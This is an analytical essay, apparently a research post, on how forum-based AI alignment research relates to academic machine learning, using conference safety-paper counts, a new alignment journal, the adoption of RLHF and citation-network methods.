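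Growth in arXiv also affects any measure that uses its total submissions as a denominator. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over the same period, according to The Insider. Even if forum authors had tripled their submissions to that section, their share would have fallen by more than half. A study should therefore follow a fixed group of authors rather than their share of arXiv, and check whether any break in the trend coincides with a new rule. Academics publishing their first paper are a useful comparison because the same rules apply to them.

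### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. It may give authors from both communities a place to publish together.

Its founders think every existing venue serves alignment research badly in some way. Besides criticizing machine learning conferences, they argue in *An Alignment Journal* that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. They also argue that workshops filter poorly and don't offer the formal publication that helps a career. Experts who review work on the forums get little academic credit for it.

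The Alignment Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They decline, without review, benchmark papers and interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model. The grokking and sparse autoencoder papers might not have qualified. Theory was mostly on the forum in the 2022 data, so the editors are trying to bring peer review to the kind of work that had received the least of it.

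The Alignment Journal's most unusual policy is to pay reviewers. In its April 2026 plans, it expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible formula started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week the reviewer beat a four-week deadline. A reviewer who also wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses would get another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished in two weeks and accompanied by the summary, would earn $1,500.

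The founders had tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly but later replies were slow, and the founders couldn't separate the effect of payment from the effect of the deadlines. They also worried that paid review might look odd to other academics, and that some reviewers, including many government employees, couldn't accept the money.

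The eight senior editors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Kosoy is a former research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has an Alignment Forum profile. Saxe is a professor of neuroscience and machine learning at University College London whose entry links to no forum profile. Jess Riedel, who helped build the 2020 database of safety papers, is one of two managing editors. The founders also want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, partly to integrate alignment with the rest of academia. Such reviewing would bring the communities into contact without creating co-authorship ties.

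Bridging the forum and academic communities may take some adjustment. One reader of the journal's first announcement said that phrases such as "core bet" and "credibly status-accruing" made it sound as if it was written for LessWrong. Dan MacKinlay, the other managing editor, replied that this had more to do with how the team tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.

In late October 2026, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none as published. Together they had three of the nine reviewers they needed. It will be some time before the journal has enough papers to show whether both communities use it.

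Those papers will also need careful counting. Authors can't also publish the same work at a conference, so a forum author who chooses the journal over NeurIPS will lower the forum's count at NeurIPS. But authors may submit a substantially expanded version of a conference paper, which a study could mistake for new work.

The journal also requires a public preprint before review. This conflicts with arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers, but the journal makes exceptions for papers that the appropriate repository doesn't allow. One of the four submissions is a critical review of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, the kind of paper that arXiv's rule covers. Papers like this would meet arXiv's condition if the journal accepted them, so more forum-style reviews could appear on arXiv.

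## Who writes the safety papers at the large conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It counts 999 safety papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026. The Alignment Journal had published nothing by late October of that year. The survey separates ecosystem-linked papers (those with a tie to an organisation, programme or funder on its list) from all other safety papers, but it does not label forum authors.

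### How the survey counted

The survey team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class was meant for papers on misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

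The team searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgments for the names on its list. A language model classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. The team retrieved the full text of about 2,300 of the 2,328 safety papers, and about 600 of those had a link to a name on the list.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
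| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. If it accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them are about safety, it will add about 440 safety papers, bringing the total for 2026 to around 1,440.

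Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same rise while testing whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Among 69,290 papers at ten conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Their share again grew most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%.

The two studies aren't independent, since they used models from the same DeepSeek family, nearly the same classes and many of the same papers. Silva also ran a second model, Gemma 4, on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but much less on whether that concern was central enough to count (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The centrality test removed 31% of the candidate safety papers, so the upward trend is more certain than the number of papers in any one year.

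### A smaller share of a larger field

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were ecosystem-linked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 with retrievable text were.

| | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem-linked safety papers | 5 | 150 | 30-fold |
| Other safety papers | 4 | 804 | 201-fold |
| Linked share of safety papers | 56% | 16% | Fell by 40 points |
| Linked share of all accepted papers | 0.19% | 1.25% | Nearly sevenfold |

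Linked papers are a much larger share of the conferences' programmes than in 2019, but the rest of safety research has grown much faster.

The 2019 share is an unreliable starting point because it is based on only nine papers. It would be 67% if the classifier missed one link, and 44% if it found one too many. The average for 2020 to 2025 is a better baseline. Subtracting the 2019 and 2026 papers from the survey's roughly 600 linked papers leaves about 445 for those years, out of some 1,320 with retrievable text. That is about a third, and it would still be at least 30% if the rounded 600 were 50 too high. By this calculation, the 2026 share is about half the average for the previous six years, though the survey team calls the decline slight.

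Missing data probably don't explain the drop. The count of 150 is a lower bound, because the search covered only listed organisations, affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments. The team also couldn't retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers, mostly because their titles had changed. Even if all 45 had links and the search missed a tenth of the other linked papers, in line with the team's estimate, the 2026 share would be about 21%.

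The list may also lack some of the newest safety organisations, in which case the search would miss more links in recent years than in early ones. Incomplete recent data can be misleading. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints on arXiv, papers with both academic and company authors seemed to have almost disappeared in the final month, with 12 out of more than 3,000, but the data for that month were incomplete. Repeating the 2026 search would be worthwhile once final versions of all the papers are available.

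### Merger, absorption or parallel growth

Any safety paper that someone at a listed organisation writes with someone outside the ecosystem has a link, so these mixed papers make up at most 16% of the 2026 total, or about 21% with the generous correction for missing links. The other 80% or so can't be such collaborations, which rules out a merger across most of the safety research at these conferences. The two sides may still be merging within the 150 linked papers, since the survey doesn't report how many of those have outside co-authors.

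The 30-fold rise in linked papers could reflect a merger, or it could mean that people from safety organisations are publishing more at conferences with the same co-authors as before. Growth in mixed papers wouldn't show which explanation is right either. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* found a growing number of papers with both academic and company authors, but that number rose only about as fast as the number of AI preprints overall, which went from roughly 1,000 a month in early 2021 to over 4,000 by mid-2025.

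The 804 papers without a link could reflect absorption or parallel growth, depending on where their questions came from. Some of the growth may not involve new questions. Suppose a professor published a paper in 2019 on altered images that fool an image classifier, and one in 2026 on prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Under Silva's rules, the first paper counts as reliability and the second as safety. The professor studied deliberate attacks on models both times and may never have read a forum post, but she now adds to the safety count because her field moved from images to language models. The conference survey uses nearly the same classes, so this probably affects its count too.

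The survey doesn't list the universities behind the 804 papers, but ETO's broader count of safety research gives some indication. Its largest producers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with Tsinghua fifth. The three universities have large machine learning departments that didn't need the forum to recruit researchers or find publishable problems.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* takes a harsher view. Its author thinks most of the nearly 4,000 papers he collected are not substantive, and that the researchers who wrote them mainly want to publish novel work, gain citations and get good jobs. If he is right, academic and forum-based safety research are growing in parallel rather than merging. However, he had been in the field for about a month and inferred these motives from the papers, so his view is better evidence of how academic safety research looks to some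 forum readers than of why academics do it.

### Leading a paper or appearing on it

The survey also assigned linked papers to a lead organisation. MATS came first with 48, followed by Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The order changes if a paper counts towards every organisation with at least one author on it, which gives Google DeepMind 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

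The first ranking favours non-profits and institutes because the survey set a stricter rule for companies. A company was credited as leader only if its own authors led the work, whereas MATS could be credited for a mention in the acknowledgments. The team also acknowledges that the classifier sometimes labelled Mila as the leader of papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a DeepMind mentor and two Berkeley students, one count lists MATS as the leader and the other includes DeepMind, but neither includes Berkeley unless it is on the list.

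Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 65 papers that their company didn't lead. These papers would be a good place to look for ties between forum authors and academics. Someone would still have to label the authors, because fellowship teams, not university laboratories, probably led some of the papers.

An ecosystem link is a poor measure of whether forum authors wrote a paper, partly because safety funders also support professors who have never used the forum. A total of 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and 10 credit the next largest philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. The measure can also miss forum authors, such as a doctoral student who has posted on LessWrong for years but whose work is paid for by a government scholarship and published with her supervisor. Forum authors could therefore have written more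 or fewer than 150 of the 2026 papers.

The count also depends on which organisations are listed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used papers from its own list of safety organisations, which includes Meta as well as DeepMind, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety. If Meta were removed from the list, a paper on chatbot attacks by nine academics and one Meta engineer would change from ecosystem-linked to outside work, unless it had some other tie.

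### Which topics reach the conferences

Some forum topics are common at the conferences and others are almost absent.

| Topic | What it involves | Conference survey, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Studying what goes on inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand deliberate attacks | 298 | 127 |
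| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people about their aims or actions | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of ideal agents | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Giving models dangerous traits on purpose, to study them | 5 | 3 |

Small differences between topic counts are unreliable. The two studies' counts differ widely for adversarial robustness and for red-teaming, but their totals for the two topics combined are close (584 and 549), so the classifiers probably used different boundaries between attacking and defending models. Each paper also gets only one main topic, but an experiment that trains a deceptive model and then looks inside it could fit under model organisms, scheming or interpretability. This may partly explain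 why model organisms has only five papers.

The gap between interpretability and agent foundations is too large for labelling to explain. In data Kirchner and colleagues collected up to March 2022, three authors had written 343 items on alignment foundations, mostly on the forum. The three conferences accepted 27 papers on agent foundations in eight years. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a forum post may take a day and a conference paper several months, but the subject has clearly not moved to the conferences the way interpretability has. It hasn't died out, since MATS still offers research streams on it for people with a strong background in mathematics.

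These numbers cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether conferences turn such work away. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so 27 acceptances would be ordinary if authors had submitted 100 papers on agent foundations. If they had submitted 400, the acceptance rate would be under 7%, which would support the Alignment Journal founders' complaint about conferences. ICLR keeps many rejected submissions public, so someone could run the same classifier on them and compare acceptance rates by topic.

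Papers on model organisms and control probably have less trouble with reviewers, since many of them report experiments on language models, which conferences accept in large numbers. Both subjects are also newer, and some of the work may have gone to workshops or stayed in preprints. Silva left out workshops and the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities might appear. The conference survey seems to have left out that track in most years too, since its totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023 exactly match Silva's main-track totals for the same three conferences.

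In 2021, forum readers were already asking which alignment research got into conferences. An answer to *What are good alignment conference papers* lists mostly robustness papers, apparently by Dan Hendrycks, who wrote the textbook mentioned earlier. But one of the compilers of the Riedel and Deibel bibliography thought Hendrycks's papers were borderline because they would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The conference survey found only nine safety papers in 2019, so decisions about a few papers like these could have changed that result considerably.

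### How mainstream research absorbed human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety method that became ordinary machine learning. People mark which of a model's outputs they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Paul Christiano says he first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a 2015 post and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He recalls that most machine learning researchers he had talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training models on expensive human judgements was impractical. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* quotes his later description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. One of those was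 debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

The 2017 paper by Christiano and his co-authors used the method on simulated robots and games. A 2019 paper by another group at OpenAI applied it to language models and, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, formalised much of the vocabulary researchers still use. Other teams then trained models to summarise text, follow instructions and answer questions with citations. By the book's account, AI companies adopted the method quickly once they turned to large language models.

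By 2023 general textbooks were presenting reinforcement learning from human feedback without mentioning its original purpose. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as integral to turning language models into "useful products like ChatGPT". *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits the 2017 paper as the method's foundation, treats the method as an established way to fine-tune models, and examines how to do so without exposing individuals' data. The method had spread to people with quite different aims, who learned of it from papers.

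Academics had been working on something similar, though, so it isn't a pure case of absorption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, an existing line of research on learning from comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) likewise cites a 2017 paper from that field alongside Christiano's as early work. Christiano thinks someone would have developed the method eventually. If so, its success shows that mainstream researchers adopted a technique that safety researchers had helped develop, but it is weaker evidence that they would adopt forum ideas with no academic counterpart, such as those in agent foundations.

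The example also shows why absorption is hard to count. An arXiv search for terms related to human feedback, reported in a 2026 LessWrong history of the field, found 25 papers for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025. The rise is too large to dismiss, but some of it reflects new vocabulary, because the search terms included "DPO", the abbreviation for a related method that researchers introduced only in 2023. A classifier that sorts papers by their main purpose can instead undercount. Under Silva's rules, research on protecting privacy during training belongs to ethics, so the 2025 privacy paper would probably not count as safety research, even though it builds directly on Christiano's method.

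## Who cites whom, and why forum citations go uncounted

Citations can reveal absorption that sorting papers by subject misses. For example, the 2025 privacy paper cites Christiano's 2017 paper regardless of how a classifier labels its subject. Tracing such citations across thousands of works would show how much forum-based and academic researchers use each other's work, but this requires a record of the references, which often doesn't exist for forum posts.

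### Four kinds of citation

In a corpus of forum posts and academic papers, a citation can run from academic work to forum work, from forum work to academic work, or from either kind to its own. As with co-authorship ties, the raw counts depend on the size of each group, so each of the four needs dividing by the number we would expect if authors ignored group:

expected citations = citations the citing group makes × the cited group's share of the literature

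ratio = observed citations ÷ expected citations

Suppose a corpus has 500 forum posts and 9,500 academic papers, so posts make up 5% of it. The papers contain 20,000 citations to other works in the corpus, and the posts contain 2,000.

| Citations | Observed | Expected from share of literature | Ratio | Expected from citation totals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic to forum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
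| Academic to academic | 19,000 | 19,000 | 1.00 | 18,000 | 1.06 |
| Forum to forum | 1,200 | 100 | 12.00 | 200 | 6.00 |
| Forum to academic | 800 | 1,900 | 0.42 | 1,800 | 0.44 |

In this example, forum posts make up 5% of the literature and receive 5% of academics' citations, which is what we would expect if academics ignored which group a work came from. Forum authors give 40% of their citations to academic papers, compared with the 95% expected if they ignored group, so all of the separation comes from forum authors' citations.

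The last two columns use a more common baseline, which replaces a group's share of the literature with its share of all citations received. Posts receive 2,200 of the 22,000 citations, or 10%, so the expected number of citations from academics to posts is 2,000, which makes academics look insular too. Academics' citations are the same as before, but forum authors cite one another so often that they have doubled the posts' share of citations. With two groups, this baseline always makes either both look insular or neither, so it can't show which one is ignoring the other.

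The share of the literature is a better baseline but harder to determine. Of the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers that Kirchner and colleagues collected, posts made up 75% before the classifier added more papers and 29% afterwards. If academics gave 5% of their citations to posts, the ratio would be 0.07 with the first share and 0.17 with the second. Counting a quick post as equal to a long paper also inflates the forum's expected share, so the calculation would be worth repeating with only the longer or more highly rated posts.

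The share also has to match the date of the citing work, since a 2020 paper can't cite a 2024 post. In fast-growing subjects, the share can change within a year or two. For example, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the step-by-step computations inside a model, grew 3.7-fold to reach 100 papers at three venues in 2025. If the number of forum posts on the subject had stayed the same, their share of citations should have fallen even if academics valued them as much as before.

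Lopsided citation is also common inside academia. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), which covers research on explaining AI systems' decisions, found that computer scientists in the field cited psychologists more often than psychologists cited them, while medical researchers cited computer scientists more often than the reverse. Citation habits also differed significantly between fields, so forum authors and academics should each be compared with their own earlier record before anyone treats an imbalance as a snub.

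### Why databases miss forum posts

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of arXiv papers that cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The conference survey mentions citation networks only as possible future work. Forum posts don't have DOIs (digital object identifiers), the permanent codes that publishers and repositories attach to documents. Standard databases are built around works with DOIs, so they would be a poor source for such a count.

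In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose references. They looked up the works behind 132,913 citations from language-processing papers in the Dimensions database, first by DOI and then by title. They found 87% of them and dropped the other 17,635. That success rate is good for most purposes, but a reference to a forum post would probably be among those they dropped.

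Papers also cite forum posts inconsistently. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper, cites at least three, two under the Alignment Forum's name and one with a LessWrong address. Every Alignment Forum post has an address on both sites, so a program that matches addresses could count one post as two works. A program that matches authors may find only a username.

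Some writers aren't sure how to treat a forum post as a source. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, someone writing a dissertation asked for help justifying a LessWrong citation. A reader replied that a post could be closest to a primary source, a news report, an unreviewed paper or a textbook chapter, depending on the post and its author. One author may therefore put a post in the bibliography while another links to it in a footnote, where a citation database is unlikely to find it.

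Google Scholar covers more of the web than most citation databases. According to the technical guide *Google Scholar*, a site has to let its crawler in, give it a way to find every article, and supply the title, author and other details in hidden tags. Articles should also be PDFs with a conventional title, author line and reference list. Forum posts don't have this format. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, a thread about LessWrong's review of its 2018 posts, one author reported that Google Scholar had indexed the Alignment Forum version of at least one of his posts. It listed no citations to the post, so he thought it had probably indexed the post because of its formatting.

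The subject came up again on LessWrong in 2023, when a user complained that neither forum offered an easy way to cite a post. Mathematicians could already copy references from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site. Commenters thought it would be simple to generate references in BibTeX, the format most machine learning researchers use, but that this would help much less if Google Scholar still didn't count the citations. One of them had got his own website into Google Scholar by adding about ten hidden tags to each page. A search had found only about 48 indexed posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site with the same problem, and some were listed under the wrong title.

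The forums don't seem to have changed much since. Yalvacer later called for a BibTeX tool on both sites and guessed that its absence was a significant reason policy reports ignored forum research (*Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*). But authors can type a reference by hand in a minute or two, so I expect doubts about the source matter more than the missing tool.

Some blogs elsewhere now have a DOI for each post through Rogue Scholar, an archive that opened in 2023. It held 171 blogs by October 2025, according to Ochsner and Pampel's *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure for the digital preservation* (2026). It has also added citation tracking, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *Rogue Scholar citation tracking launches to production* (2025). Crossref, which registers DOIs, can recognise an ordinary link to a post as a citation of that post, even if the link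 is older than the DOI. It found 22 citations to Open Access News, a blog that closed in 2010 and joined the archive in 2025.

If LessWrong adopted DOIs, years of old citations could appear in databases at once. A study that dated each citation by when a database added it would then show a false burst of academic interest in the forum. Using the citing paper's publication date avoids this.

Forum citations could be counted without waiting for any of this. Liu and colleagues extracted their citations from the source files that authors upload to arXiv with their papers. Someone could search the same kind of files for the two forums' web addresses, including those in footnotes, and check the matches by hand. The search would miss references that give only a title and papers whose authors didn't upload source files, but it would provide a minimum count for each year.

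### Pingbacks

Each forum post lists the other posts that link to it. These links, called *pingbacks*, give a rough count of citations between forum posts. Links from posts to arXiv and conference sites could be used to count the forum's citations of academic work, so a copy of the forum is enough to fill half the citation table.

Rankings of posts by pingback are rare. In *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, someone replied that LessWrong had no live count, only a one-off analysis from late 2023. The person asking wanted the list to learn the site's vocabulary, and expected "More Dakka" to rank near the top because other posts mentioned it so often. A popular post may collect pingbacks mainly because it defines a phrase that people like to use, whether or not anyone builds on its argument.

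A link also takes less effort than a formal reference. An author who publishes a ten-part series and links each part to all the earlier ones creates 45 pingbacks, even if no one else has read it. A fair comparison with papers would exclude self-citations from both counts and treat several links from one post to the same work as one citation.

### Works with references or readers in common

Two works can be related even if neither cites the other. *Bibliographic coupling* counts the earlier works that both cite, so a 2023 forum post and a 2023 conference paper that share 12 references have a coupling strength of 12. *Co-citation* counts the later works that cite both. If five later papers cite both the post and the conference paper, their co-citation count is five.

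Coupling would show whether the two communities draw on the same background reading. It suits forum posts because it relies on the references in a post, which anyone can extract from the page. Most of the papers that posts link to are also already in databases. Researchers can measure coupling as soon as both works are public. However, nearly everyone who studies language models cites the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of them, so a study should give less weight to more common shared references.

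Co-citation would show whether later authors treat forum posts and academic papers as parts of one literature. If forum authors regularly cite a post and a conference paper together but academics cite only the paper, then only the forum authors are treating the two as one literature. Co-citations take years to build up, and like ordinary citation counts, they miss any references to posts that databases don't record.

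Coupling could also rise under parallel growth, since both communities might start citing the same reports from AI companies without reading each other's work. Coupling is most useful when measured alongside direct citations. Two groups that share many references but rarely cite each other are probably working on similar problems separately, which some academics say happened in interpretability.

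### Two communities in interpretability

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied the insides of language models with little contact between them. The older one grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that deals with text and speech. By 2016, its members were analysing how neural networks represent grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. In 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

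The mechanistic community began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish his work from the usual method of the time, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a model's answer. His approach was new in computer vision, but when his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, the older community was already pursuing similar aims there. Many of the newcomers who followed came from outside machine learning and worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival.

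Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their research on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other blogs, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community argued against publishing because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newcomers may have mistaken the academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know the discussion existed.

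Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community, and to the older community if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability at ACL. This division is similar to the one between forum-based and academic research, but not the same, because Olah's group worked at AI companies and published on its own websites, and the older community was only one part of academic machine learning.

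When mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, the academics complained mostly about citations. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others said that mechanistic researchers were reinventing existing tools. One example is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one input into its processing of another to see what changes. Neel Nanda's guide to the field traced the technique to a 2022 paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Reading lists for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022, so a student could finish one without learning about the older research.

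The examples are good evidence that mechanistic researchers missed relevant papers, but they don't show how often, and Saphra and Wiegreffe didn't count citations between the two groups. Most of the examples are social media posts by people from the older community, where Saphra and Wiegreffe did their own earlier work. They discussed their paper with Nanda and Olah, which makes serious errors about the newcomers less likely.

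Forum culture may not be the main reason for the missing citations either. Saphra had earlier found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Mainstream machine learning researchers were already neglecting language research before the mechanistic community reached it. A study could separate the effect of forum culture from that of changing fields by comparing forum authors with academics who moved from vision to language at the same time. If both groups cited the older work equally rarely, changing fields would explain the gap.

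Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) come closest to a citation count in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper published at the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus all the works that these papers cited or that cited them. They sorted the papers into conference tracks, training a classifier for those outside the original set, and found that most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks. Other tracks also received many outside citations, so interpretability was not unusual in this respect.

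They studied how interpretability research had affected the rest of NLP, so they didn't need to divide the field into two communities. But they published their data, so someone could label the lead authors with Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule and build a citation table for each year. These tables would probably overstate how much mechanistic papers cite the older work. The network leaves out any paper that neither cites nor is cited by an ACL or EMNLP paper, so the mechanistic papers that cite the least older work are the most likely to be missing.

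Mosbach and colleagues also used the *citation success index*, which is the chance that a random work from one group has more citations than a random work from another. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. The index would suit a comparison of posts with papers because it depends on how typical works compare, while average citation counts can depend on a few famous ones.

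### After the clash

Saphra and Wiegreffe saw some signs that the two communities were coming together by 2024. Mechanistic workshops often invited speakers from the older community, and mechanistic researchers were submitting more papers to general machine learning conferences. These researchers still mostly avoided ACL's interpretability track and BlackboxNLP, where the older community published. ACL has since dropped a rule on preprints that had discouraged them.

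Many academics had also started calling their own work "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe link this partly to incentives, since the term attracted students, and safety funders had given millions of dollars to research under that name. Searching for the word is therefore a risky way to measure merging. An NLP researcher who studied the same attention patterns in 2019 and 2025 could appear to have joined the mechanistic community because she added the word to her later paper's title. Such relabeling may account for some of the growth to 100 mechanistic papers in 2025.

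Later accounts are more optimistic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says the clash began a productive dialogue that led both sides to reconsider and combine their methods, but that academics had not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes scattered research communities as having "increasingly converged" under the term. Neither account is based on a count of who cited whom. They also differ on how far academics have adopted the label, perhaps because usage changed between 2025 and 2026.

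The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is firmer evidence. The paper has almost 30 authors from AI companies, safety non-profits and universities, including Neel Nanda; Atticus Geiger, who had led one of the 2020 papers on activation patching; and Mor Geva, a co-author of the citation study by Mosbach and colleagues. Nanda, Geiger and Geva had also helped organise a mechanistic workshop at ICML in 2024. So by 2025 some people on either side of the dispute were working together. But an agenda paper with this many authors creates hundreds of co-authorship ties at once, and its authors may have had little to do with one another outside it.

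A yearly citation table would show whether this contact led the communities to merge. If it did, mechanistic papers from 2024 onwards should cite the NLP work of 2016 to 2020 more than earlier mechanistic papers did, after adjusting for that NLP work's shrinking share of the literature. The older NLP community should also cite mechanistic work that first appeared on the forums.

### Credit, criticism and courtesy

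Citations between the communities are not always a sign of merging, though some do credit the other community's work. For example, academic papers cite a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist as the source of the *logit lens*, a way of reading off a model's provisional answer at each layer.

Other citations are critical or incidental. Liu and colleagues classified 21% of the human citations in their NLP papers as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mere mentions. "Contrasting" includes methods that a paper claims to improve on, so fewer than a fifth of the citations are outright criticism. A language model assigned the labels, and it matched the majority view of three human readers on 73% of a sample of 90 sentences. Even allowing for errors, most of the citations seem to provide background.

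Courtesy citations are harder to detect. Authors may cite a paper because a reviewer asked them to or because everyone else does. Mosbach and colleagues found that highly influential papers outside interpretability often cited its findings without relying on them. Similarly, an academic may add three forum-based papers to a list of related work without changing her research.

Authors can also use forum research without citing the forum. Someone who learned about grokking from Nanda's 2022 post may cite the 2023 paper on the same work instead, because readers and reviewers are more likely to trust it. The forum author who urged people to put their posts on arXiv gave this as an advantage. If a study labels each work by where it appears, it counts these citations as academic, and the forum seems to lose influence as its ideas spread. A study can fix this by treating the post and the paper as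 a single work, with the date and origin of the earlier version.

The reverse also happens. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* cites Alignment Forum posts, including one in which Stephen Casper of MIT critiques mechanistic research. This counts as a citation of forum work if classified by venue, but if classified by author it could be one academic citing another. As with co-authorship, computing the table under both rules is safest.

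### Citations chosen by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to suggest references and draft literature reviews, and the models don't choose references as people do. Liu and colleagues removed each citation sentence from 1,746 papers at three NLP conferences in 2025. They gave six models the surrounding sentences, the paper's title and a few other details, and asked each to write a replacement with the same number of references. The papers had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the original choices.

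To measure how close authors were to the people they cited, Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers from ten years of co-authorship. Citing your own work counts as zero steps and citing a direct collaborator as one. They averaged the distances between the first and last authors of each pair of papers.

| | People | GPT-5.1 | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to cited authors | 3.40 steps | 3.65 steps | 3.65 to 3.89 steps |
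| Citations to oneself or a direct collaborator | 7–10% | Under 1.6% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 14% | 11–17% |

Even when the citing and cited papers belonged to the same research field, the average distance between them was about 3.3 steps for people and 3.6 for GPT-5.1, so the difference is not only due to models citing work from other fields. People also cited the closest papers when supporting their own work, whereas the models' choices barely varied with the purpose of the citation.

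This could raise cross-citation between forum authors and academics even if they never met or read each other. Suppose academics give 8% of their citations to themselves and their collaborators, all of them academics, and 5% of the rest to forum-based work. Forum-based work then gets 4.6% of their citations. If a model chose the references and the 8% fell to 1%, that share would rise to about 4.95%. This is a relative increase of about 8%, which couldn't explain a doubling on its own but could easily be mistaken for a slow trend towards merging.

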